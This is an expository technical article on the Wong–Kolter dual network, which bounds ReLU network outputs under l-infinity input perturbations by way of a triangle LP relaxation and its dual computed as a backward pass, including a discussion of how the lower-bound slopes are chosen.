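# The Wong–Kolter dual network for bounding ReLU network outputs

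## The verification problem and its linear relaxation

The Wong–Kolter dual network computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's outputs when an adversary can change the input slightly. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University devised it in 2017 and published it in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018). It is a method of neural network verification, a field that tries to prove that every input in one given set produces an output in another. Here the input set contains every slightly altered copy of one example, and the goal is to prove that the network classifies them all correctly.

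Wong and Kolter wanted proofs of robustness because tests had been unreliable. When one attack on a classifier fails, another may still succeed. Researchers would propose defences and others would break them, and many of the defences in ICLR 2018 papers were broken before the review period had ended.

### Networks, perturbations and margins

A feedforward ReLU network alternates between two operations. Write z₁ = x for the input. Then

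ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ for i = 1, …, k−1,

zᵢ = max{ẑᵢ, 0} for i = 2, …, k−1.

The matrices (or convolutions) Wᵢ and vectors bᵢ are the network's weights and biases, which are fixed after training. The maximum is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its input ẑ is called the pre-activation. The last vector, ẑₖ = f(x), has no ReLU after it and holds one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

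The adversary may add to x any perturbation Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so each coordinate of x (each pixel, if x is an image) changes by at most ε. The reachable inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a small box around x. An adversarial example is a point in this box that the network misclassifies even though it classifies x correctly.

The margin is the true class's score minus a rival class's score. It equals cᵀẑₖ, where c has a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. If the margin is positive over the whole box, the network never classifies an input in the box as that rival. Verifying an example therefore means finding the lowest margin over the box for each rival.

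### Why the exact minimum is hard

Without the ReLUs, the network would be affine, and its minimum over the box would have a simple formula. An affine function aᵀx + β is smallest at the corner of the box where every coordinate has moved by ε against the sign of its coefficient. Its value there is aᵀx + β − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

Each ReLU acts as a switch that is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. For any one pattern of switches, the network is affine on the inputs that produce the pattern, and a linear program finds the lowest margin among them. (A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities, and good solvers have existed for decades.) But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver that goes through the patterns may face 2ⁿ subproblems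 for n units, and they observed this exponential growth in practice too.

Many of the switches never move, though. Let ℓ and u be guaranteed lower and upper limits on a unit's pre-activation over the whole box. If u ≤ 0, the unit outputs zero whatever the adversary does, and if ℓ ≥ 0 it passes its pre-activation through unchanged. Such a unit is stable and calls for no choice. Only an unstable unit, with ℓ < 0 < u, does. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) encodes an unstable unit exactly with one extra variable δ that may only be 0 or 1:

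z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1−δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces z = ẑ, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. The worst-case time to solve the resulting mixed integer program still grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

Researchers don't expect to find a way around the search, because the problem is NP-complete and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in every case. Katz and colleagues offered a proof that translates logical formulas into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1 and equals 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can act as an "or". A network that adds up one such output per clause reaches the total number of clauses only when the input satisfies the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both directions of the proof and repaired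 them. They used the on/off pattern as the certificate for a "yes" answer, since checking a known pattern only requires solving a linear program. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, but solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed cap.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that enumerating the regions on which the network is affine is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slow any algorithm for logical satisfiability must be. They also prove that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. These results leave little hope for a fast method that is accurate on every network.

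These statements concern worst cases, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. But *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the solver from Katz and colleagues can need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of a single example on a network of that size.

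Salman and colleagues divide verifiers into exact ones, which settle every question but take exponential time, and relaxed ones, such as Wong and Kolter's, which are efficient but leave some questions open. The best current tools combine the two. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, computes fast linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that the bounds already settle. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed integer programming. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call verification an open problem.

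### From the adversarial polytope to the triangle

Wong and Kolter look at the problem from the output side. They define the adversarial polytope as the set of all score vectors that allowed perturbations of x can produce:

𝒵_ε(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The name "adversarial polytope" is a little misleading, because the set of reachable outputs is generally not convex. For example, a network with one input x in [−1, 1] could have the two outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its reachable outputs form an L made of the segments from the origin to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (½, ½) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but no input produces it.

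The set of reachable scores can be non-convex, but replacing it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, would not change the minimum margin. This is because the margin is linear in the scores, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its hull. Minimising over the hull is therefore exactly as hard as the original problem. Wong and Kolter instead minimise over a larger convex set that they can write down, and they build it one ReLU at a time.

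Plot a unit's output z against its pre-activation ẑ between ℓ and u. For an unstable unit the graph is a bent line, flat from ℓ to 0 and then rising to the point (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line with the region that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ).

The first two inequalities keep z on or above the ReLU, and the last keeps it on or below the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). The three inequalities enclose the triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose area is −ℓu/2. The slack is greatest at ẑ = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any z from 0 up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ), which is ½ when ℓ = −1 and u = 1.

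The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. Salman and colleagues describe its lower edge as the greatest convex function that nowhere exceeds the ReLU, and its upper edge as the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below it. Allowing the switch δ in the mixed integer program to take any value between 0 and 1, then eliminating it from the four inequalities, gives the same triangle.

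Wong and Kolter credit the triangle relaxation to Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, which used it inside an exact solver. A satisfiability solver chose on/off states for the units one after another. Before each new choice, a linear program with triangles for the undecided units checked whether the states chosen so far could still lead to a solution. If they could not, the solver discarded every completion of that partial pattern. Wong and Kolter use the relaxation without this search.

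### The linear program in full

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle gives a larger set of attainable score vectors, the convex outer polytope 𝒵̃_ε(x). Minimising the margin over it is a linear program. Its variables are all the activations z and ẑ in the network, while the weights, the biases, the limits ℓ and u, the input x and the vector c are constants. Write Iᵢ⁻ for the units of layer i that are always off, Iᵢ⁺ for those that are always on, and Iᵢ for the unstable ones. The program is to minimise cᵀẑₖ subject to these constraints:

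| Constraint | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | i = 1, …, k−1 | exact |
| x − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x + ε | every input coordinate | exact |
| zᵢⱼ = 0 | j in Iᵢ⁻, i = 2, …, k−1 | exact |
| zᵢⱼ = ẑᵢⱼ | j in Iᵢ⁺, i = 2, …, k−1 | exact |
| zᵢⱼ ≥ 0, zᵢⱼ ≥ ẑᵢⱼ, (uᵢⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ)zᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ(ẑᵢⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ) | j in Iᵢ, i = 2, …, k−1 | relaxed |

All the error comes from the last row. If the box is so small that no unit is unstable, that row is empty, the network is affine on the box, and the program returns the true minimum. The LP bound is the optimum of this program for given ℓ and u.

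### What a positive bound proves

The convex outer polytope contains every score vector that the adversary can reach, so the LP bound, which is the minimum margin over the polytope, is never above the true minimum margin. If the bound is positive, the true margin is positive everywhere in the box. If the bound is positive for every rival class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

A negative bound does not prove that the example is unsafe, because the point at which the program attains it may not correspond to any input. For example, suppose a network has a single input x, perturbed by at most ε around 0, and two hidden units with the same pre-activation ẑ = x. Their outputs are s and t, and the margin is ¼ + s − t. In the network s and t are always equal, so the margin is ¼ for every input and the example is safe at any ε. In the linear program, however, s and t are separate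 variables, each tied to ẑ only through its own triangle. At ẑ = 0 the triangles allow s = 0 and t = ε/2, which gives an LP bound of ¼ − ε/2. This bound proves safety when ε < ½, but when ε ≥ ½ it is zero or negative even though the true margin is still ¼.

Each triangle is the tightest relaxation of its own unit, and the looseness comes from treating the units' errors as independent. The looseness also grows with ε, because a larger ε widens the triangles and makes more units unstable. Wong and Kolter drew both polytopes for random networks with four hidden layers of 100 units. The outer polytope was an extremely good approximation to the true one at ε = 0.05, but a much weaker one at ε = 0.25.

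The same test works on unlabelled inputs, with the predicted class in place of the true one. If all the bounds are positive, every point in the box receives the same class, so the input cannot be an adversarial example made by perturbing a correctly classified example by at most ε. Wong and Kolter flag every other input as suspicious. This catches every adversarial example of size ε but also flags some inputs that are not adversarial. A certified prediction can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the whole neighbourhood.

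### Lower bounds without solving anything

Proving safety requires a positive lower bound on the margin, which need not be the tightest. Duality provides lower bounds. One can see how with a small linear program, which minimises 2p + 3q subject to p ≥ 0, q ≥ 1 and p + q ≥ 4.

- Twice the first constraint plus three times the second gives 2p + 3q ≥ 3.
- Twice the third plus once the second gives 2p + 3q ≥ 9.

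Both conclusions are true, and neither required a solver. The second is the best possible, since p = 3 and q = 1 give exactly 9. The multipliers are the variables of the dual program, which maximizes the bound. Any non-negative multipliers that reproduce the objective are a feasible solution of the dual. By weak duality, each such solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, though a poor choice gives a weaker one. If a linear program has a finite optimum, the best multipliers give a bound equal to it. This is strong duality, which Salman and colleagues prove for a wider class of layer-by-layer relaxations.

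The two-unit network shows how this works on a margin. With ε = 0.4, adding half of s ≥ 0 to half of s ≥ ẑ gives s ≥ ẑ/2, and the upper bound on the other unit gives t ≤ (ẑ + 0.4)/2. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels ẑ, so the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, which proves by hand that the example is safe. Wong and Kolter's central result is that a backward pass through a modified copy of the network produces feasible multipliers for a network of any depth.

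Solving the linear programs directly takes too much computation. Each example requires one program for each incorrect class, with as many variables as the network has activations. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes and 10,000 test images, so a single evaluation requires solving 90,000 linear programs. Training on the bound would require 540,000 for each pass through the 60,000 training images, and earlier solutions could not be reused because the weights change during the pass.

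The other obstacle is that the program takes the bounds ℓ and u as given. They must hold for every input in the box, or the triangles may exclude values the network can produce, which would invalidate the proof. They must also be reasonably tight, because loose bounds enlarge the triangles and cause stable units to be treated as unstable. But a hidden unit's lowest pre-activation is the minimum output of the shorter network that ends at that unit, so from the second hidden layer onwards, finding it exactly means solving the same kind of problem as the original, once for every unit.

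## The dual program as a backward pass

If valid bounds ℓ and u are known for every hidden unit, the dual of the linear program can be written as a network that runs from the output back to the input (Wong and Kolter, Theorem 1).

### A multiplier for each constraint

The hand proof for the two-unit network multiplied a few inequalities by chosen numbers and added them up. Wong and Kolter treat the whole program in this way and name a multiplier for each constraint:

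| Constraint | Multiplier | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | νᵢ₊₁ | any |
| z₁ ≤ x + ε | ξ⁺ | ≥ 0 |
| −z₁ ≤ −x + ε | ξ⁻ | ≥ 0 |
| −z ≤ 0, at an unstable unit | μ | ≥ 0 |
| ẑ − z ≤ 0, at an unstable unit | τ | ≥ 0 |
| −uẑ + (u − ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ, at an unstable unit | λ | ≥ 0 |

Each unstable unit has its own multipliers μ and τ for the two lower edges of its triangle, and λ for the upper edge. Stable units need no extra multipliers because we can substitute z = 0 or z = ẑ directly into the other equations.

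The next step is to move each constraint to one side, multiply it and add it to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L = cᵀẑₖ + Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀ(ẑᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢzᵢ − bᵢ) + ξ⁺ᵀ(z₁ − x − ε) + ξ⁻ᵀ(x − ε − z₁) + Σ [−μz + τ(ẑ − z) + λ((u − ℓ)z − uẑ + uℓ)],

where the last sum runs over the unstable units. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the terms with ν vanish and the other added terms are zero or negative, so L is at most cᵀẑₖ. Now minimise L over all values of z and ẑ, including values that break the constraints. The minimum can't exceed the LP bound, so it is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

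### Which multipliers are feasible

L is linear in z and ẑ, and a linear function of an unrestricted variable has no minimum unless the variable's coefficient is zero. The multipliers therefore give a usable bound only if every coefficient in L is zero. Write ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁. Collecting the coefficients variable by variable gives these stationarity equations:

- For the output ẑₖ: νₖ = −c.
- For the input z₁: ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂₁.
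- For a unit that is always off: ν = 0.
- For a unit that is always on: ν = ν̂.
- For the output z of an unstable unit: (u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂.
- For the pre-activation ẑ of an unstable unit: ν = uλ − τ.

Wong and Kolter print μ instead of τ in the last equation. It should be τ, the multiplier for z ≥ ẑ, because that constraint involves the pre-activation and z ≥ 0 does not. The error does not affect the theorem, because the sum μ + τ is fixed and can be split between the two in any proportion.

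Once all the equations hold, z and ẑ drop out of L and only constants remain:

−Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − (x + ε)ᵀξ⁺ + (x − ε)ᵀξ⁻ + Σ uℓλ.

The dual program maximises this expression subject to the stationarity equations and the sign conditions.

### Splitting the signal at an unstable unit

The equations can be worked through backward, layer by layer, starting from νₖ = −c. Each step multiplies ν by the transposed weights to get ν̂ for the layer below, then uses ν̂ to find that layer's ν. At a stable unit, ν̂ determines ν. At an unstable unit there is still a choice, because the equation for z fixes only the difference between (u − ℓ)λ and μ + τ. If ν̂ = 3, for instance, the two quantities could be 3 and 0, or 5 and 2.

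To narrow the choice, Wong and Kolter use complementary slackness, a standard fact about linear programs. At an optimum, a multiplier can be positive only if its inequality holds with equality. So λ > 0 requires the point (ẑ, z) to lie on the upper line of the triangle, and μ + τ > 0 requires it to lie on one of the lower lines. They argue that it can't lie on both, because ẑ would then go beyond ℓ or u. Either λ or μ + τ must therefore be zero, and the two quantities are the positive and negative parts of ν̂:

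(u − ℓ)λ = [ν̂]₊ and μ + τ = [ν̂]₋.

(The lines do in fact meet at the ends of the interval. This affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it is valid.)

What remains free is how μ and τ divide up [ν̂]₋. Let α be the share that goes to τ, so that τ = α[ν̂]₋ and μ = (1 − α)[ν̂]₋, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. Substituting into ν = uλ − τ gives

ν = u/(u − ℓ) · [ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋.

If α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and ν̂ is negative, both lower inequalities have positive multipliers. At an optimum, this can happen only where the lower lines cross, at ẑ = 0. Wong and Kolter expect this to be relatively rare, but it happens in the two-unit network, whose worst relaxed point is at ẑ = 0, which is why the hand proof took half of each lower inequality.

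### The dual network and ordinary backpropagation

Putting the cases together gives the complete recursion:

νₖ = −c,

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁ for i = k−1, …, 1,

and, for each unit j in layers i = k−1, …, 2,

- νᵢⱼ = 0 if j is in Iᵢ⁻ (always off),
- νᵢⱼ = ν̂ᵢⱼ if j is in Iᵢ⁺ (always on),
- νᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ/(uᵢⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ) · [ν̂ᵢⱼ]₊ − αᵢⱼ[ν̂ᵢⱼ]₋ if j is in Iᵢ (unstable).

Wong and Kolter write the dual network as g_θ(c, α), where θ denotes the weights and biases. Like the original network, it alternates linear maps with simple functions applied unit by unit. Its input is −c, and the slopes α enter as additional inputs at the hidden layers. At an unstable unit, the function is a leaky ReLU, a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. One pass produces a feasible solution of the dual program for any choice of slopes between 0 and 1.

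The pass closely resembles backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained. Let δ be the gradient of the margin with respect to a layer's pre-activations, at the unperturbed input x. The two computations then compare as follows:

| Step | Backpropagation at x | Dual network over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | δₖ = c | νₖ = −c |
| Go back through a linear layer | δ̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀδᵢ₊₁ | ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁ |
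| Unit off for every input in the box | δ = 0 | ν = 0 |
| Unit on for every input in the box | δ = δ̂ | ν = ν̂ |
| Unstable unit | δ = δ̂ if the unit is on at x, otherwise 0 | ν = u/(u − ℓ) · [ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋ |

The linear steps are identical to those of backpropagation, so software that can backpropagate through a convolution can also run that step of the dual network. Because of the minus sign at the start, a positive ν̂ at a unit means that raising the unit's output would lower the margin. The adversary therefore wants the output to be high, and the upper line limits how high it can go. If ν̂ is negative, the adversary wants the output to be low, and a lower line sets the limit.

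The only other difference is in the unstable row. Backpropagation depends on whether the unit is on at one input, while the dual network depends on the range of the unit's pre-activation over the whole box. A unit that is off at x contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a small perturbation would turn it on and lower the margin. The dual network includes that possibility in its bound.

### The value of the bound

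It remains to put the multipliers into the dual objective. Since ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂₁, the two input terms add up to −xᵀν̂₁ minus ε times the sum of all the entries of ξ⁺ and ξ⁻. The bound is highest when this sum is as small as possible, which means that ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of ν̂₁ and their entries sum to ‖ν̂₁‖₁. At an unstable unit, uℓλ equals uℓ/(u − ℓ) · [ν̂]₊, which is the same as ℓ[ν]₊. The result is

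J_ε(x, ν) = −Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ᵏ⁻¹ Σ_{j in Iᵢ} ℓᵢⱼ[νᵢⱼ]₊.

Theorem 1 states that the dual of the linear program is to maximise J_ε(x, g_θ(c, α)) over all slopes α in [0, 1].

**Biases and nominal input.** The terms −Σνᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ and −xᵀν̂₁ add up to the margin of an affine network at the unperturbed input x. In this network, each ReLU is replaced by multiplication by the slope that the backward pass used at that unit, which is 0, 1, u/(u − ℓ) or α. If no unit is unstable, the sum is the true margin at x.

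The term −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the most that the adversary can take off this affine margin, which it does by moving every input coordinate by ε in the harmful direction. Each coordinate lowers the margin in proportion to the size of its entry in ν̂₁, so a coordinate with a zero entry has no effect. When Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network for MNIST on their bound, many of its first-layer filter weights came out close to zero, which they attribute to this term.

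Relaxing the ReLUs contributes a summand ℓ[ν]₊ to the bound for each unit, and this summand is zero or negative. For a unit with ν̂ > 0, it equals −ν̂ times the largest vertical gap between the ReLU and its upper line, which is −uℓ/(u − ℓ). If ℓ = −1, u = 1 and ν̂ = 2, the gap is ½ and the summand lowers the bound by 1. The reduction is small when ℓ or u is close to zero, because the unit is then almost stable.

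The last sum contains only part of the loss from relaxation. Units with ν̂ < 0 use a lower line through the origin, which has no constant term and so adds nothing to the sum. This line still lies below the ReLU on at least part of the interval, and the resulting error enters the bound through the values of ν in earlier layers and through ν̂₁.

If no units are unstable, the sum is empty, ν̂₁ is the negative gradient of the margin, and J reduces to the exact formula for an affine network.

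### Why every slope gives a valid bound

Weak duality guarantees that J is a lower bound for every α in [0, 1]. Work on CROWN, a verifier that carries linear bounds backwards through a network, also contains an elementary proof that follows the margin through the layers without using multipliers. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves the step for a single ReLU layer as a lemma: replacing each ReLU in a weighted sum by its lower line if its weight is positive, and by its upper line if its weight is negative, cannot increase the sum.

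In the notation of the dual network, the margin starts as cᵀẑₖ = −νₖᵀẑₖ. Substituting ẑₖ = Wₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁ + bₖ₋₁ turns it into −ν̂ₖ₋₁ᵀzₖ₋₁ − νₖᵀbₖ₋₁, so each unit of the last hidden layer contributes −ν̂z. There are two cases at an unstable unit:

- If ν̂ > 0, the upper line gives z ≤ u/(u − ℓ) · (ẑ − ℓ), and therefore −ν̂z ≥ −νẑ + ℓν.
- If ν̂ < 0, the lower line gives z ≥ αẑ, and therefore −ν̂z ≥ −νẑ.

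In both cases the contribution is now linear in ẑ with coefficient −ν, and the argument repeats one layer down. When it arrives at the input, it has shown that every x′ in the box satisfies

margin(x′) ≥ −ν̂₁ᵀx′ − Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ + Σ ℓ[ν]₊.

The right-hand side is an affine function that lies below the margin everywhere in the box, and J is the minimum of that function over the box. Salman and colleagues derive the same recursion from both the primal and the dual, and show that it reproduces the dual network for any α between 0 and 1.

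The elementary proof requires only that the limits ℓ and u are valid and that the slopes α lie in [0, 1]. Outside this range, the line αẑ rises above the ReLU, for positive ẑ if α > 1 and for negative ẑ if α < 0. The slopes may differ between units and between rival classes, and a bad choice within the range only weakens the bound. Wong and Kolter's choice, α = u/(u − ℓ), makes the whole backward pass linear in c.

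### Other perturbation sets

The shape of the perturbation set directly affects only one term of J, the minimum of −ν̂₁ᵀΔ over allowed perturbations Δ. If the constraint is ‖Δ‖ₚ ≤ ε for some p ≥ 1 instead of ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε, Hölder's inequality gives |ν̂₁ᵀΔ| ≤ ε‖ν̂₁‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some allowed Δ attains this bound. The ℓ1 norm in J therefore becomes the ℓq norm, the dual of the ℓp norm.

| The adversary's limit | Term in J | Value when ν̂₁ = (3, −4) |
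|---|---|---|
| ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε: every coordinate may move by ε | −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ | −7ε |
| ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε: the Euclidean length is at most ε | −ε‖ν̂₁‖₂ | −5ε |
| ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ ε: the absolute changes sum to at most ε | −ε‖ν̂₁‖∞ | −4ε |

Under the ℓ2 limit, the best attack points in the direction of ν̂₁. Under the ℓ1 limit, the best attack puts the entire perturbation on the most sensitive coordinate, here the one with entry −4. Wong and Kolter note the extension to other norms, but all experiments in their 2018 paper use ℓ∞ perturbations.

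Salman and colleagues give a formula that covers any convex input set S. It replaces the input terms −xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ with minus the largest value of ν̂₁ᵀx′ over x′ in S. The backward recursion keeps its form, but its slopes may change because ℓ and u must now hold over S.

### When the best slopes reach the LP bound

If maximising J over α is the dual program, as stated in Theorem 1, then by strong duality the best slopes give exactly the LP bound, not just a valid bound. This depends on the claim that the upper line and a lower line of the same triangle are never active together.

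Complementary slackness allows λ and μ + τ to be positive at once when the pre-activation equals one of its bounds, because the upper line meets z = 0 at ẑ = ℓ and z = ẑ at ẑ = u. Adding the same amount s > 0 to (u − ℓ)λ and to μ + τ leaves ν̂ unchanged in the stationarity equations. This directly lowers the dual objective by −uℓs/(u − ℓ), but it also permits values of ν that no α in [0, 1] can produce. The dual network searches only the solutions with s = 0, and the best solution might have s > 0.

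It does not if every pre-activation that the relaxed earlier layers can produce at an unstable unit lies between that unit's ℓ and u. The following argument is not in Wong and Kolter's proof. Widening the intervals in the first hidden layer by a tiny amount enlarges the triangles there and slightly increases the range of pre-activations in the second hidden layer. We then widen the second layer's intervals by a little more than that increase, and continue in this way to the last hidden layer. Now no feasible pre-activation at an unstable unit reaches either end of its interval, so the upper and lower lines are never active together, and the best slopes attain the optimum of the widened program.

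As the widening shrinks to zero, the optimum of the widened program approaches the original LP bound, because its feasible points stay in a bounded region and their limits satisfy the original constraints. The maximum of J also approaches its original value, because J depends continuously on ℓ, u and α. The two optimal values are equal for every positive widening, so they are equal in the limit.

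Wong and Kolter's method meets the condition because it computes ℓ and u with the dual network, and a dual bound on a hidden unit is never tighter than the corresponding LP bound. For their networks, the gap between J and the LP bound comes only from the choice of α.

Tighter limits from another source can create a second gap. Suppose the input x lies in [−1, 1] and two first-layer units both have pre-activation x, with outputs s and t. The second hidden layer has one unit, with pre-activation ẑ = s − t and output h, and the margin is ½ − h. In the real network s = t, so h is 0 and the margin is ½ for every x. The first-layer triangles, however, allow s and t to differ, so ẑ can take any value from −½ to ½.

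Suppose an exact solver supplies the much tighter valid limits ℓ = −0.1 and u = 0.1 for the second-layer unit. Its triangle then has h ≤ 0.1 everywhere, so the LP bound is 0.4. The dual network instead uses the upper line h ≤ (ẑ + 0.1)/2 and bounds ẑ through the first layer, where the best slope gives ẑ ≤ ½. This gives h ≤ 0.3 and a bound of only 0.2. The bound of 0.4 comes from multiplying the upper-line inequality −0.1ẑ + 0.2h ≤ 0.01 by λ = 10 and adding ẑ − h ≤ 0 with τ = 1, which leaves h ≤ 0.1. The recursion doesn't allow both multipliers to be positive here, because ν̂ = 1 forces τ = 0.

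Theorem 1 is therefore slightly too strong when stated for arbitrary limits. The value 0.2 is still a correct bound, and it improves on the 0 that both the linear program and the dual network give with limits of −½ and ½.

Salman and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u as an explicit restriction when they minimise the Lagrangian. Then subtracting the smaller of the upper and lower multipliers from both never lowers the bound, so the two never need to be positive at once. But ν is now a separate variable, and no slope relates it to ν̂. They call the backward recursion greedy and claim only that its value is at most the optimum.

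Branch-and-bound verifiers constantly encounter the problem of the missing multipliers. Each split assumes ẑ ≥ 0 at an unstable unit in one case and ẑ < 0 in the other, which adds constraints that the earlier layers don't imply. Wang and colleagues give the example of two inputs x and y in [−1, 1]. Ordinary bound propagation limits a ReLU's input x + y to [−2, 2], but it can't use the constraint x − y ≥ 0 from a split at another unit.

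Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split and includes it in the backward pass. In Wong and Kolter's notation, a unit the split assumes is on gets ν = ν̂ + β instead of ν̂, and one it assumes is off gets ν = −β instead of 0. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, just as any α in [0, 1] does. Wang and colleagues show that optimising over both α and β solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with the split constraints included.

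## The free slopes and the cost of fixing them

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives valid bounds, but one choice may prove an example safe where another fails. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − ℓ) at every unstable unit and don't adjust the slopes further. The backward pass then takes little compute, but these fixed slopes can fail to prove an example safe when other slopes would work, even in a network with three hidden units.

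### What a slope does to the triangle

The triangle relaxation bounds a unit's output from below by two lines, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − α, the second by α and adding them gives

z ≥ αẑ.

This single line through the origin replaces the two lower sides of the triangle. It is flat when α = 0 and follows the diagonal z = ẑ when α = 1.

The replacement lets in points that the triangle excludes. If ẑ is negative, the relaxed output can fall to αẑ, which is below zero, although no ReLU ever produces a negative output. If ẑ is positive, the relaxed output can fall short of the true one by (1 − α)ẑ. Raising the slope makes the error on the negative side worse and the error on the positive side better. For a unit with ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the trade-off looks like this:

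| Lower slope α | Lowest output allowed | Largest error of the lower line | Area between the lower and upper lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3, at ẑ = 3 | 6 |
| ¾, which is u/(u − ℓ) | −¾ | ¾, at both ends | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1, at ẑ = −1 | 2 |

The triangle has an area of 1.5, so every single line gives something away.

A unit's slope matters only if its ν̂ is negative, and only through the value of ν that the backward pass carries down to the input. Contributions from different units add up in ν̂₁ and can cancel, so the best slope for one unit depends on what the other units contribute.

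### The fixed slope and the reasons for it

Wong and Kolter use a formula that makes the slope close to 1 when a unit is on for most of its interval and close to 0 when it is off for most of the interval. They give two reasons for this choice.

One is that it makes the backward pass linear. The dual network already multiplies positive values of ν̂ by u/(u − ℓ). If α is the same number, negative values get the same factor, and the rule at an unstable unit shrinks to ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂. Each hidden layer then multiplies ν̂ by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, whose entries are 0 for units that are always off, 1 for units that are always on and u/(u − ℓ) for unstable ones. The whole pass becomes a product of matrices:

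ν̂ᵢ = −WᵢᵀDᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ ⋯ Dₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ᵀc.

The matrices in this product don't depend on c, so the same ones work for every rival class. Replacing c with −c, which turns a lower bound into an upper bound, only flips the sign of the product. With other slopes, the factor at a unit depends on the sign of ν̂, which can change with c, so each c needs its own pass. Fixing the slopes saves the most work for hidden units, because the method needs both a lower and an upper bound for each one.

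Their other reason comes from a second derivation of the dual, in an appendix, that uses conjugate functions. It does not hold up. The derivation treats each triangle as a whole instead of giving a multiplier to each side. An unstable unit then contributes to the dual objective the smallest value of νẑ − ν̂z over its triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so the contribution is the smallest of three numbers:

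- νℓ, at the corner (ℓ, 0),
- 0, at the corner (0, 0),
- (ν − ν̂)u, at the corner (u, u).

If ν̂ is negative and ν = αν̂, the first number is αν̂ℓ and the third is −(1 − α)ν̂u. Both are zero or positive for every α from 0 to 1, so the contribution is 0. Outside that range, one of them is negative and lowers the bound. The calculation therefore recovers the permitted range of slopes but gives no reason to choose one slope over another within it.

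Wong and Kolter conclude instead that u/(u − ℓ) is the largest slope that does not weaken the bound, since a larger one would add a penalty of (u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂ − ν)u. But their formula for the penalty keeps only the positive part of a total, and for these larger slopes the total is (1 − α)uν̂, which is never positive when α ≤ 1. The extra penalty is always cut off at zero. (When ν̂ is positive, the three corners do single out u/(u − ℓ): the contribution is highest when ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂. But that is the slope of the upper line, which was never in question.)

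A simpler argument, which they don't make, gives some support to the same choice. The lower line's error is α|ℓ| at the left end of the interval and (1 − α)u at the right end. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens exactly when α = u/(u − ℓ). This slope therefore minimizes the worst error at a single unit, without taking the rest of the network into account.

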